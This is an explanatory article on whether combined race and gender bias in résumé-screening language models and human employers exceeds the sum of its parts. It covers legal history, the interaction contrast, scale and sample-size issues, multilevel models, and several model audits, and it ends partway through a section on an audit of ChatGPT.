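# Intersectional bias in automated hiring: does combined race and gender disadvantage exceed the sum of its parts?

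## The question and the four groups it compares

Intersectional bias in automated hiring occurs when software that scores or ranks job applicants treats them unequally based on a combination of characteristics. Researchers have most often studied the combination of race and gender, usually by comparing four groups: White men, White women, Black men and Black women. If a system favors White applicants over Black ones and also favors one gender over the other, both effects apply to a Black woman or a Black man. The combined effect may be equal to, larger than or smaller than the sum of the two. Findings from studies of human employers and of language models differ on which of these happens, and on which group is most disadvantaged when the combined effect exceeds the sum.

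*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) cites recent estimates that as many as 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, use AI in hiring.

### Screening and name audits

Screening is the stage between collecting applications and choosing whom to interview. A program gives each résumé a score for its fit with a job description, sorts the résumés by score, and passes the top of the list to a recruiter. The score can come from a chat model that the employer asks to rate the résumé, or from an embedding model, a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the résumé and the job description are.

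Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated embedding-based screening. They used each job description as a query to search the résumés. For each pair of job description and résumé, they computed the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and averaged it over ten wordings of the instruction. They then shortlisted the top 10% of résumés for each job. A group's selection rate is the share of its résumés that make these shortlists. Small differences in score matter most near the cutoff, where they determine whether a recruiter opens the application.

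To find out whether race or gender affects the outcome, researchers run a name audit, also called a correspondence experiment, using applications that are identical except for the name. To test human employers, they send the applications to real vacancies and count callbacks, which are decisions to move an applicant to the next stage. To test a model, they feed in the résumés and look at the scores or the shortlist. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They used twenty first names for each group, including Ebony and Latisha for Black women, Demetrius and Dewayne for Black men, Stacy and Kristine for White women, and John and Joe for White men. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which Black and White Americans are about equally likely to have.

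Since the rest of the résumé stays the same, any systematic difference in selection must come from the name. This is an advantage over figures on who works where, which mix an employer's choices with differences in who applied and with what qualifications. But a name is a limited stand-in for a person's race and gender (Wilson and Caliskan themselves call it "reductive and incomplete"), and names also differ in other ways, such as how common they are.

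### DeGraffenreid and Crenshaw's argument

The question predates automated hiring and comes from American employment law. In 1975 five Black women sued General Motors and their union over layoffs at an assembly plant in St. Louis. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1970 the company kept women off most of the assembly line. Some women worked in the cushion room, making seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. Before 1970 the plant's only Black woman employee was a janitor. General Motors hired 17 Black women for production work in 1970 and 1971, none in 1972, and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it laid off workers on the principle of last hired, first fired. The layoffs reached everyone hired after May 24, 1968, so every Black woman in production lost her job.

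In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against Black women who had sued General Motors. The judge held that they could sue for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed partly because General Motors had hired women for years, though those women were White. The judge thought the race claim belonged with another suit against the company. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning, but it upheld part of the outcome on other grounds.

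Three years later, another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). A Black woman had applied for a post that went to a Black man, at an agency where most of the staff were women. The court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or White women, so treating those two groups fairly is no defense. Wilson and Caliskan report that the Ninth Circuit recognized combined race and sex claims in *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), that later courts applied that decision inconsistently, and that California wrote such claims into state law in 2024.

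The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw took *DeGraffenreid* as her starting point in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the article that gave intersectionality its name. She argued that courts modeled sex discrimination on White women's experience and race discrimination on Black men's, so Black women had protection only where their experience matched one or the other. She wrote that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and compared discrimination to traffic at a crossing, where an injury can come from cars traveling in one direction or in several at once. In her account, a Black woman may face the kind of discrimination White women face or the kind Black men face. She may also face "double-discrimination", the combined effects of practices that disadvantage by race and practices that disadvantage by sex, or discrimination as a Black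 woman, which is not the sum of the two. Double discrimination can be additive, so Crenshaw's list leaves room for both answers to the statistical question.

Her claim also covers more than statistics can measure. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another of her cases, the court would not let a Black woman represent all the women at the firm because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. It then limited her to statistics on Black women, who were too few to prove her claim. In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women showed racial discrimination throughout a pharmaceutical plant, yet the court refused to extend the remedy to Black men. These complaints are about who may represent whom and whose experience counts as the standard case, so a finding that race and gender effects simply add together in some hiring system would not answer them.

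Later writers have read intersectionality in many ways. Hancock, in *When Multiplication Doesn't Equal Quick Addition*, describes it as both a normative argument and an approach to empirical research, and Gasdaglis and Madva list readings that range from claims about the nature of oppression to claims about causal modeling. The political scientists Block, Golder and Golder (2023), in *Evaluating Claims of Intersectionality*, set a stricter test: "no interaction effect, no intersectionality". That seems too strong for Crenshaw's whole argument, but it is right for the claim that a particular system penalizes Black women beyond the sum of its race and gender effects, a claim that selection rates can refute. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) use the same test in *LLM GerryMandering*, an audit of how language models judge invented Indian personas, and call it a working definition, separate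 from the theory's own.

### The interaction contrast

The test needs one number, the interaction contrast. It is the race gap among women minus the race gap among men:

(Black women − White women) − (Black men − White men)

Higher outcomes are better for the applicant. If the contrast is zero, the effects are additive, meaning that being Black lowers the outcome by the same amount for women as for men. A negative contrast means that being Black lowers the outcome more for women, and a positive contrast means that it lowers the outcome more for men. The rates below are invented and give the percentage of each group that reaches the shortlist.

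| White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Race gap among women | Race gap among men | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 44 | 40 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| 50 | 46 | 44 | 36 | −10 | −6 | −4 |
| 50 | 52 | 44 | 51 | −1 | −6 | +5 |

In the top row, White women's rate is 4 points below White men's, and Black men's is 6 points below. Subtracting both gaps from the White men's 50 gives 40, exactly the Black women's rate. Black women are worst off, but their disadvantage equals the sum of the two gaps. In the middle row the sum still predicts 40, but Black women reach only 36. This 4-point shortfall is an extra penalty, the part of a group's disadvantage that the separate race and gender effects do not predict. In the bottom row White women do slightly better than White men, so the sum predicts 50 + 2 − 6 = 46 for Black women, but they reach 51.

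The Fifth Circuit judges had the extreme case in mind. Suppose an employer shortlists 50% each of White men, White women and Black men, but 40% of Black women. There is no race gap among men and no gender gap among White applicants. The contrast is −10 percentage points, so all of the Black women's loss is extra penalty.

All four rates are necessary. A study of women alone might find that White women get 46 and Black women 40, and report a combined race and gender effect, but the top row shows that men can have the same gap. Such a study could also miss an interaction. If White and Black women both get 46 while White men get 50 and Black men 44, race makes no difference among women, but the contrast is still +6. Block, Golder and Golder make the general point that neither a difference within one group nor the lack of one establishes whether there is an interaction.

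These contrasts are in percentage points, and comparing ratios or odds can give a different result. In real data, chance will also move the contrast away from zero, so distinguishing a small contrast from noise takes a large sample.

### Three claims that sound alike

Reports of intersectional bias often conflate three claims about Black women: that they are the worst off, that they are more disadvantaged than race or gender alone would make them, and that their disadvantage exceeds the sum of the separate race and gender disadvantages. Only the third claim is about the interaction contrast.

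The group that ranks last can have a positive, negative or zero contrast. For example, if White men are at 50, White women at 44, Black men at 42 and Black women at 40, Black women rank last. But adding the separate race and gender gaps would put them at 36, so the contrast is +4.

For Black women, faring worse than under either attribute alone means doing worse than both White women, who share their gender, and Black men, who share their race. When White men do best, this is the same as Black women coming last. Separate race and gender effects can produce this result just by adding together, though many audits of language models have treated it as evidence of an interaction. If one attribute lowers a score by 4 points and the other by 6, a person with both scores 10 points lower. To test how badly this rule of comparison can mislead, Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets with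 real effects for each attribute and no interactions. They applied the rule together with the usual significance test, which checks only whether identity makes any difference at all. The rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups per dataset, and at least one in every dataset.

The same rule can miss a real interaction when the race and gender effects have opposite signs. Suppose White men get 50 points, White women 58, Black men 44 and Black women 48. Black women are not last, since Black men get fewer points. Among White applicants, women get 8 points more than men, and among men, Black applicants get 6 points fewer than White applicants. Adding both differences to White men's 50 points gives a prediction of 52 for Black women, 4 more than they get.

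### One number, two readings

Four rates give only one interaction contrast, but its description depends on the starting group, which causes a good deal of apparent disagreement. In the earlier example, the rates were 50 for White men, 52 for White women, 44 for Black men and 51 for Black women. Starting from White men, the sum predicts 46 for Black women, whose actual rate is 5 points higher. Starting from White women, being a man lowers the rate by 2 points among White applicants and being Black lowers it by 1 point among women, so the sum predicts 49 for Black men, whose actual rate is 5 points lower. One researcher could report a protective effect for Black women and another an extra penalty for Black men, using the same data and arithmetic.

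Health researchers usually choose the starting group by convention. *Languishing in the crossroad*, a review of studies of inequality in mental health, compares everyone with the doubly privileged group and calls what is left after subtracting the two single gaps the "excess intersectional disparity". *Intersectional equity in health care*, a study of gender and education in northern Sweden, likewise starts from highly educated men. The equivalent in hiring is to start from White men. That is reasonable on social grounds, but in the example just given the system selects White women most often, and a researcher who started from them would report the other result.

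A study can also measure each group against the overall averages instead of a reference group. With rates of 50, 46, 44 and 36, the average is 44 overall, 40 for Black applicants and 41 for women. Addition then predicts 40 + 41 − 44 = 37 for Black women, 1 point above their actual rate. White men are also 1 point below their prediction, while White women and Black men are each 1 point above theirs. The contrast of −4 is now divided equally among the four groups, so a study that reports a departure of one point and a study that reports a contrast of four may have found the same thing.

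So the contrast can establish that race and gender interact, but researchers need some other basis for describing a particular group as carrying the extra penalty, such as the ranking of the four groups or a theory of how the bias arises. Block, Golder and Golder count fifteen ways that two characteristics with two values each can intersect, and they ask researchers to say in advance which one their theory predicts.

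### Four views

One view is that the extra penalty falls on Black women, which implies a negative contrast. A second is that it falls on Black men, which implies a positive contrast, with Black men at or near the bottom. A third is that the effects of race and gender add, so the contrast is zero or too small to matter, even where one group is clearly worst off. The last is that the pattern depends on the job. The contrast may be negative for one occupation and positive for another, so an average over many occupations could be near zero, as it would be if the effects added.

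## How to test whether disadvantage exceeds the sum

Four callback rates are enough to compute the interaction contrast, but whether it is zero depends on whether the rates are compared as differences or as ratios. Suppose an employer calls back 10% of White men, 8% of White women, 5% of Black men and 4% of Black women. In percentage points, the Black callback rate is 5 points lower than the White rate among men and 4 points lower among women, so the contrast is (4 − 8) − (5 − 10) = +1. In ratios, the Black rate is half the White rate among both men and women, so there is no interaction.

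Both calculations are correct, but they predict different callback rates for Black women. Subtracting the two gaps from White men's rate gives 10 − 2 − 5 = 3%. Multiplying that rate by the two ratios gives 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4%. When race and gender both lower the rate, the multiplied prediction is always higher, so any actual rate between the two is better than the additive prediction and worse than the multiplicative one. If this employer called back 3.5% of Black women, one researcher could report that they do better than the sum of the two gaps predicts, and another that they face an extra penalty.

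Many studies use log odds instead. The odds of a callback are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, so a 10% callback rate means odds of 10/90, or about 0.11. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, unlike percentages, which is one reason logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses them. In the example, the log-odds contrast is +0.01, which is close to zero because odds and rates are nearly equal when callbacks are rare, though they diverge at higher rates.

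Log odds also give the same answer, apart from the sign, whether a researcher counts callbacks or rejections, but ratios do not. The rejection rates in the example are 90%, 92%, 95% and 96%, so being Black raises the chance of rejection by 5.6% for men and 4.3% for women. The rejection ratios therefore show an interaction that the callback ratios did not.

However, few readers can picture a change in log odds. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, recommend converting back to probabilities. The researcher computes each group's predicted probability from the full model, then subtracts the probability predicted from the main effects alone. The difference is the part of the probability that comes from the interaction.

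### Cut-offs and rounding

A screening program that scores résumés and shortlists the highest-scoring ones changes the scale again. In the invented example below, each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The gaps in mean score are exactly additive, with women 2 points below men and Black applicants 4 points below White applicants.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast |
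|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 70 | 68 | 66 | 64 | 0 |
| Percentage scoring above 80 | 15.9 | 11.5 | 8.1 | 5.5 | +1.8 |
| Percentage scoring above 54 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 88.5 | 84.1 | −1.8 |

Under the strict cut-off, Black men lose more shortlist places to the race penalty than Black women do, and under the lenient one they lose fewer. The program treats the four groups the same way in both rows, but the number of applicants close to the cut-off differs. Bell curves thin out toward their ends, and women start farther below the strict cut-off than men, so the 4-point penalty drops fewer of them below it. Black women still do slightly worse in that row when the rates are compared as ratios, since their rate is 48% of White women's and Black men's is 51% of White men's.

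Rounding has the same effect on a smaller scale. In an example from Rahul and colleagues, a hidden score starts at 2.2, each of two identities adds 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. A chat model that rates résumés in whole numbers from 1 to 5 can produce such interactions even if the underlying scores are additive.

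An interaction that comes from a cut-off affects applicants by changing who gets an interview. But it is weak evidence that the model responds to Black women or Black men as a distinct category, and an employer could reverse it by lengthening the shortlist. *Methodological considerations in the analysis of time-to-event outcomes with MAIHDA* (2026), a letter about health research, similarly notes that in survival data an interaction can be absent on one scale and appear on another purely because of the transformation between them, and need not be evidence of intersectionality.

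The right scale therefore depends on the question. Percentage points measure how many opportunities a group loses. In the first example, Black women receive 40 fewer callbacks per 1,000 applicants than White women, and Black men receive 50 fewer than White men. Ratios suit comparisons between jobs with very different callback rates, and they match the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Raw scores are best for finding out how a model responds to names before any employer sets a threshold. Log odds are useful when a researcher also needs to adjust a yes-or-no outcome for other features of the application. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, since it can determine whether the contrast is positive or negative. They should also publish all four rates so that readers can calculate the contrast on another scale.

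### Testing the contrast itself

Chance affects all four rates. The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance by which chance moves it. Researchers usually call a gap significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the true gap is zero.

Testing for an interaction requires comparing the race gap among women with the race gap among men directly. Finding that only one gap is significant does not show that the two differ, though readers could draw that conclusion from pairwise tests like those in Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit. Suppose an audit sends 1,600 applications per group and callback rates are near 20%. Black women trail White women by 3 points, and Black men trail White men by 2 points. Each gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the women's gap is significant at 2.1 standard errors and the men's gap, at 1.4, is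 not. This does not show that race matters only for women, because the contrast between the gaps is −1 point with a standard error of 2 points. If the true contrast were zero, chance would still produce one at least this large about 60% of the time.

This result does not support the additive view either. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −5 to +3 points. That range includes an extra penalty of 4 points for Black women and one of 2 points for Black men. To show that race and gender effects add, a researcher has to set a limit below which a contrast is too small to matter, then collect enough data to exclude anything larger. If the limit is 1 point in either direction, this takes almost 100,000 applications at a 20% callback rate, even if the estimate is exactly zero.

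### Why the contrast needs more data

These samples are large because the contrast combines four noisy averages, each from a quarter of the data. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) sets out the algebra. If N applications are divided equally among the four groups, and outcomes are independent with the same standard deviation σ in every group, the variance of each group's average is σ² divided by the number of applications in that group. When independent averages are added or subtracted, their variances add.

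The main effect of race is the average for all Black applicants minus the average for all White applicants. Each average uses N/2 applications and has a variance of 2σ²/N, so the difference has a variance of 4σ²/N and a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction contrast uses four averages of N/4 applications each. Each average has a variance of 4σ²/N, so the contrast has a variance of 16σ²/N and a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice that of the main effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, measuring the contrast as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many applications.

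Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a callback rate of 20%, the standard deviation σ is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Detecting a main effect of 1 percentage point then takes about 50,000 applications, and detecting a contrast of 1 point takes about 200,000. A contrast of 4 points takes roughly 12,500 applications, and one of 10 points takes roughly 2,000.

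The figure of 16 in Gelman's title comes from a further assumption, that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Halving an effect quadruples the sample it needs, and this multiplies the first factor of four. Gelman (2023), in a follow-up of nearly the same title, calls the assumption a default and works through alternatives, which carry over easily to hiring. Suppose the race gap averages 4 points:

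| Gap in one gender | Gap in the other | Size of contrast | Sample, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 16 times |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 times |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | the same |

The last row shows the situation the Fifth Circuit described, in which an employer discriminates only against Black women. A study big enough to detect the average race gap would also detect that interaction. A mild extra penalty on top of broad racial discrimination is much harder to detect.

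If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, a study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for the interaction. When such a study reports a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance. Gelman warns especially against studies that look for a main effect, fail to find it, and then turn to interactions. A large contrast from a small audit therefore deserves some suspicion, particularly if nobody predicted it.

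Regression output can hide part of this problem. If a researcher codes Black and woman as 0 or 1 and includes their product, the coefficient on the product is the contrast. The coefficient on Black is then the race gap among men only, though readers often mistake it for the average gap. Because it uses half the data, its standard error is larger than the average gap's. The contrast's standard error is twice the average gap's but only about 1.4 times that of the gap among men, so comparing it with the coefficient on Black makes the contrast seem easier to estimate than it is.

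### Paired designs and repeated names

These numbers assume independent applications. An audit can reduce the number of scores it needs by giving the same résumé all four names and computing the contrast within each résumé. A strong résumé tends to score well under every name, so most of the variation between résumés cancels out. If scores of the same résumé under any two names have a correlation of ρ, the number of scores needed falls to 1 − ρ times the original. With a correlation of 0.9, 200,000 scores become 20,000. The number needed for the main effect falls by the same factor, so the contrast still needs four times as many scores. Pairing is easy with a language model that scores each résumé in a fresh session, but an employer who receives four copies of one résumé may notice.

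Reusing the same names limits an audit's precision. An audit with twenty names per group can produce a million scores, but it still samples only twenty of the names that signal each group. Suppose names within a group differ in their effect on callbacks with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This variation alone gives the contrast a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, however many résumés the researchers run. Treating every score as independent ignores this and gives a standard error that is far too small.

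### The single-attribute criterion

The single-attribute criterion, as Rahul and colleagues call it, flags a combined group when it fares worse than each group with only one of its attributes. They trace versions of it to several published audits, including *ABLEIST*, a 2026 audit of disability bias in hiring scenarios that language models write.

Other audits compare a combination with only one of its parts. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), a benchmark for testing combinations of attributes, records how a model's bias score changes when researchers insert a second attribute into a text that already has one. When they added race to texts about gender, one model's score on a text-continuation task rose from 0.855 to 0.891, whether the race was White or Black. Mentioning race therefore affects the score, but the rise cannot show that race and gender interact. According to Rahul and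 colleagues, the benchmark does not fit an additive prediction across all attributes.

The single-attribute criterion can flag an interaction where there is none. Rahul and colleagues describe each persona by several numbers, such as attributed anxiety and depression, so a group's shift from the average has a direction as well as a length. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects simply add, a Muslim woman is 3 points from the average on anxiety and 4 on depression, which by Pythagoras's theorem puts her 5 points away overall. Because 5 is more than either 3 or 4, the criterion flags an interaction.

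More generally, call the two shifts u and v, where v is the shorter. If the shifts simply add, the combined shift is u + v, and its squared length is |u|² + |v|² + 2u·v. The term u·v is positive if the shifts point in similar directions and negative if they oppose each other. The combined shift is longer than u whenever u·v is greater than −|v|²/2. For shifts of equal length, the criterion therefore flags every additive combination with less than 120 degrees between the shifts. If the shifts oppose each other more strongly than that, the criterion can miss a real interaction.

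The usual significance test does not solve this problem, because it compares the observed excess with the excess found after shuffling identities among the personas. Shuffling removes the separate effect of each attribute as well as any interaction between them.

Rahul and colleagues' alternative, the Additive Intersectional Screen, first fits a regression that gives each attribute its own effect and has no interaction terms. For each pair of attribute values, it measures how far the group's average lies from the regression's prediction. To estimate how large that distance can get by chance, the researchers keep each persona's predicted answers and randomly flip the signs of the residuals, which cancels out any interaction but preserves the separate effects. They repeat this 2,000 times and base the threshold on the largest departure among all 738 groups in each round. This is meant to keep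 the chance of falsely flagging even one group near 5%.

They compared the methods on the interaction-free datasets described earlier, which they had built from models' real answers, and on versions of those datasets to which they had added interactions.

| Measure | Chance benchmark | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% |
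| Single-attribute criterion | Separate effects kept | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from the additive prediction | Separate effects kept | 0.09 | 84% |

In the middle row, a better chance benchmark removes nearly all the false flags, but the criterion misses two thirds of the interactions. Most of the missed interactions are at a right angle to the group's overall shift. For planted interactions of 0.4 standard deviations, the repaired criterion found 43% of those along the shift and none of those at a right angle to it, while the additive test found 38% and 53%, respectively.

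The comparison of 32% with 84% somewhat favors the new test, because the planted pattern copied interactions that this test had found in real answers. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. The percentages also don't transfer directly to hiring, because a callback rate or a résumé score is a single number. Shifts can only go up or down, so no interaction can lie at a right angle. The false flags do carry over to hiring, because two penalties on a single score always point the same way.

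### The audit of 13 open models

To collect real answers, Rahul and colleagues generated 10,000 Indian personas that vary in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, caste and religion. Each appears in a short scene, such as a queue at a ferry landing. Thirteen open models (whose weights anyone can download) then rated every persona on 82 questionnaire items about personality, empathy, anxiety and depression.

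On the nine trait scores computed from these items, the additive test flagged an average of 22 of the 738 groups per model (3.0%). The single-attribute criterion with shuffled identities flagged 52 (7.1%), and only about nine groups appeared on both lists.

The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation was the largest of any pair in every model. To check it, the researchers used the paired design described above, which they call counterfactual quartets. They wrote each persona in four versions, changing man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer, both or neither. The interaction appeared in all 13 models and was about five times as large as in a reference quartet of small changes in age and class, where they expected almost none. In another quartet, they changed Brahmin to Dalit and rich to poor working class. That interaction was larger than the reference in 12 of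 the 13 models, but the main audit had missed it because too few personas shared those labels.

The presence of these interactions was more consistent than their direction. With the main prompt wording, models typically rated the anxiety of queer transgender personas 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. When the researchers reworded the prompts, this shift weakened or disappeared in most models. Only about half of the flagged groups were flagged again in a new sample of personas. An auditor who used one wording and one sample could easily have reported an extra penalty, or a protective effect, that would not appear with a second wording.

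The study does not settle the question about hiring, because its personas are Indian, it does not compare Black and White applicants, and the models attributed traits to people without selecting anyone for a job. The test also becomes inaccurate when answers are whole numbers. On synthetic answers rounded to a questionnaire scale, it flagged at least one group in 20% of datasets with no planted interaction, four times the intended rate. That figure excludes groups in which rounding alone had created a detectable interaction. The study's registered plan, read literally, counts those as errors too, which raises the figure to 40%. Every published alternative the researchers tried did worse, with false flags in at least 73% of datasets.

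An audit that compares four groups on one outcome tests only one interaction contrast, so it does not need a correction for 738 simultaneous tests. It does need a correction if it repeats the test for many jobs. With nine occupations, no true interactions and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant contrast is 37%. A researcher who highlights the one occupation that stands out therefore has to correct for all nine tests.

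### Multilevel models for many groups

Researchers who study health inequalities often compare hundreds of groups, some with very few people. Their main tool is multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). As Evans and colleagues explain, it treats each combination of characteristics as a group that individuals belong to, much as students belong to schools. A first model estimates how much the groups differ. A second adds the separate effects of gender, race and other characteristics, and the remaining difference between groups is the estimated interaction.

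The method also applies shrinkage, pulling each group's estimate toward the additive prediction, most strongly for small groups. This protects against reading too much into a few unusual people. *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows that these estimates are usually closer to the truth than simple group averages. It also reports that the additive part accounts for 60% to 95% of the variation between groups in most applications. The figure was 91% in one study it discusses, which covered the reading scores of 5,451 German students in 40 groups. Six of those groups were at least 10 points away from the additive prediction, but only one of these differences was statistically significant.

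Leckie and colleagues acknowledge that shrinkage makes the estimates "biased towards additivity". In their illustration, with ten people per group and mostly additive inequality, the model keeps only 15% of a group's true departure from the sum. A true extra penalty of 10 points would, on average, be estimated as 1.5 points.

In *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA*, Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) ran simulations with known interactions and found that the leftover group effects in MAIHDA do not by themselves show which groups are better or worse off. Those effects are departures from averages over an artificial population in which all groups are the same size, so researchers have to combine them with the main effects before interpreting them. Bashir similarly objects that the method describes a hypothetical population, and regards it as a descriptive tool whose results can fit several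 social theories.

There is also a risk of false findings. Bell, Holman and Jones (2019), in *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, found that shrinkage prevents chance results when the groups do not truly differ. But when real main effects or interactions exist and the researcher has not included them as separate terms, shrinkage weakens and some groups look significant by chance. In Rahul and colleagues' tests on rounded answers, MAIHDA produced at least one false positive in 29 of 30 datasets.

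With only two races and two genders, MAIHDA has little information to use. Once the model accounts for both main effects, the four group residuals are all the same size, a quarter of the interaction contrast, with alternating signs. An ordinary interaction term estimates this single quantity without shrinkage. MAIHDA becomes more useful when an audit adds age, disability or class and the number of groups grows faster than the data for each.

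## The view that Black women bear the extra penalty

This view implies a negative interaction contrast. It draws on three ideas that predate language models: double jeopardy, multiple jeopardy and intersectional invisibility. Their predictions differ, and none of them predicts a negative contrast in every case.

### Double jeopardy and multiple jeopardy

In *Multiple Jeopardy, Multiple Consciousness*, King (1988) credits the term "double jeopardy" to Frances Beal, an activist in the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a civil rights organization. In an essay that King dates to 1972, Beal wrote that Black women suffer all the prejudice that falls on Black people and, as women, "the additional burden of having to cope with white and black men". The word "additional" suggests a sum, but the passage is also consistent with a burden greater than the sum, since a woman who faces sexism from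 men of two races may carry a heavier gender burden than a White woman does.

King, a sociologist, objected that most people who used the term treated the two discriminations as "merely additive". Her alternative, multiple jeopardy, describes racism, sexism and class oppression as interdependent, meaning that the weight of each depends on the others. She wrote the relationship as racism multiplied by sexism multiplied by classism. Her formula multiplies burdens and does not work for callback rates, where multiplying predicts a milder disadvantage than adding does.

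Some of the harm she describes is also different in kind. Enslaved Black women did the same labor and suffered the same brutal punishments as Black men, but slaveholders also raped them and profited from the children they bore. The equivalent in hiring would be a stereotype about Black women that has no counterpart for Black men or White women.

King's income figures show how a group can come last without an extra penalty. In 1984 the median income was $16,467 for White men, $9,448 for Black men, $6,949 for White women and $6,164 for Black women. The contrast is +$6,234, because the race gap was about $7,000 among men and less than $800 among women. Subtracting the race gap among men and the gender gap among White people from White men's income would predict −$70 for Black women, which is impossible. The contrast is also positive when measured in ratios, since Black men had 57% of White men's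 income and Black women had 89% of White women's.

King's second table breaks down 1979 incomes by education. Among women without a high school diploma, Black women had $343 less than White women, but among those with a bachelor's degree they had $1,558 more. Black men had less than White men at every level. Incomes also depend on hours and occupation, so these figures do not measure discrimination by employers. King concluded from them that the relative importance of race, gender and class varies with the setting. Her theory therefore predicts that these factors interact, but not that the interaction always disadvantages Black women.

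### Intersectional invisibility

Social psychologists proposed the idea of intersectional invisibility in 2008. They argued that people think of a group in terms of its typical member. In a society that treats men and White people as the norm, they reasoned, people picture a man when they think of Black people and a White woman when they think of women. A Black woman fits neither picture, so others tend to overlook her. King quotes the writer bell hooks, who made much the same observation in 1981.

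A recruiter who has nothing against a Black woman may still overlook her when a post opens, which is a different kind of harm from rating her poorly. The hypothesis also predicts some protection for Black women, because if people direct their hostility at the typical Black person they have in mind, Black men receive most of it. The contrast could then be negative where applicants have to stand out to be chosen, and positive where rejections come from active hostility. Because the hypothesis allows either sign, a single audit can hardly refute it unless the researchers commit to one sign in advance.

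### How each could work in a screener

If double jeopardy operated in a screening program, the model would have separately learned to associate Black names and women's names with weaker candidates. In an embedding model, both associations would then move a résumé with the name Latisha away from the job description. If both shifts were small, the similarity would fall by roughly their sum. A negative contrast could still appear once the employer applied a lenient cut-off.

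Multiple jeopardy would likely arise in automated hiring through a stereotype about which jobs Black women do. King notes that discrimination long confined Black women to low-status, low-paid work. A model trained on text that reflects this history could associate their names with such work, and the penalty would then be largest for well-paid professional jobs.

Invisibility could arise from sparse or distorted training text. If Black women's names seldom appear near words such as "engineer" or "attorney", the model may learn only a weak association between them. If most text about women concerns White women, and most text about Black people concerns men, what the model learns about either group may not carry over to Black women. Scarcity could also protect Black women, because the text would contain fewer hostile descriptions of them.

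Correcting for race and gender one at a time might not solve such a problem. Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues gave a similar warning in *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021), after testing eight early models for bias involving gender, religion and disability. They had each model continue 280 descriptions, such as "an autistic Muslim man", and measured how positive the resulting sentences were. They thought combined bias was unlikely to follow any consistent rule, whether additive or multiplicative.

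The rarity of a name could also explain an extra penalty, whatever the applicant's race. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Over 300,000 responses, the models preferred popular names, and popularity had a larger effect than race. An audit that used rare names for Black women could therefore find an extra penalty that a White woman with a rare name would also face. The models also preferred names that were less stereotypically male, which fits poorly with double jeopardy's assumption that women's names start at a disadvantage. However, the task did not involve job applications.

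### Lippens's audit of ChatGPT

Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, tested whether ethnicity and gender interact when ChatGPT screens CVs. The audit used 1,920 real vacancies in 23 occupations from the Flemish public employment agency in Belgium. For each vacancy, Lippens wrote 18 CVs identical apart from the name, which signaled a man or a woman from one of nine groups: Arab, Asian, Black American, Central African, Dutch, Eastern European, Hispanic, Turkish and White American. "Dutch" refers to the language, and every applicant had Belgian nationality. In June 2023 Lippens submitted all 34,560 combinations to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The model received one CV at a time, in Dutch, and rated from 1 to 100 how likely it was to invite the applicant to an interview.

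The regression used Dutch men as the reference group and included an interaction term for women in every group except the Dutch. Each term is an interaction contrast, with Dutch applicants taking the place usually held by White applicants. For Turkish applicants, the contrast was −1.78 points (standard error 0.48; p = 0.003 after Holm's correction for multiple tests).

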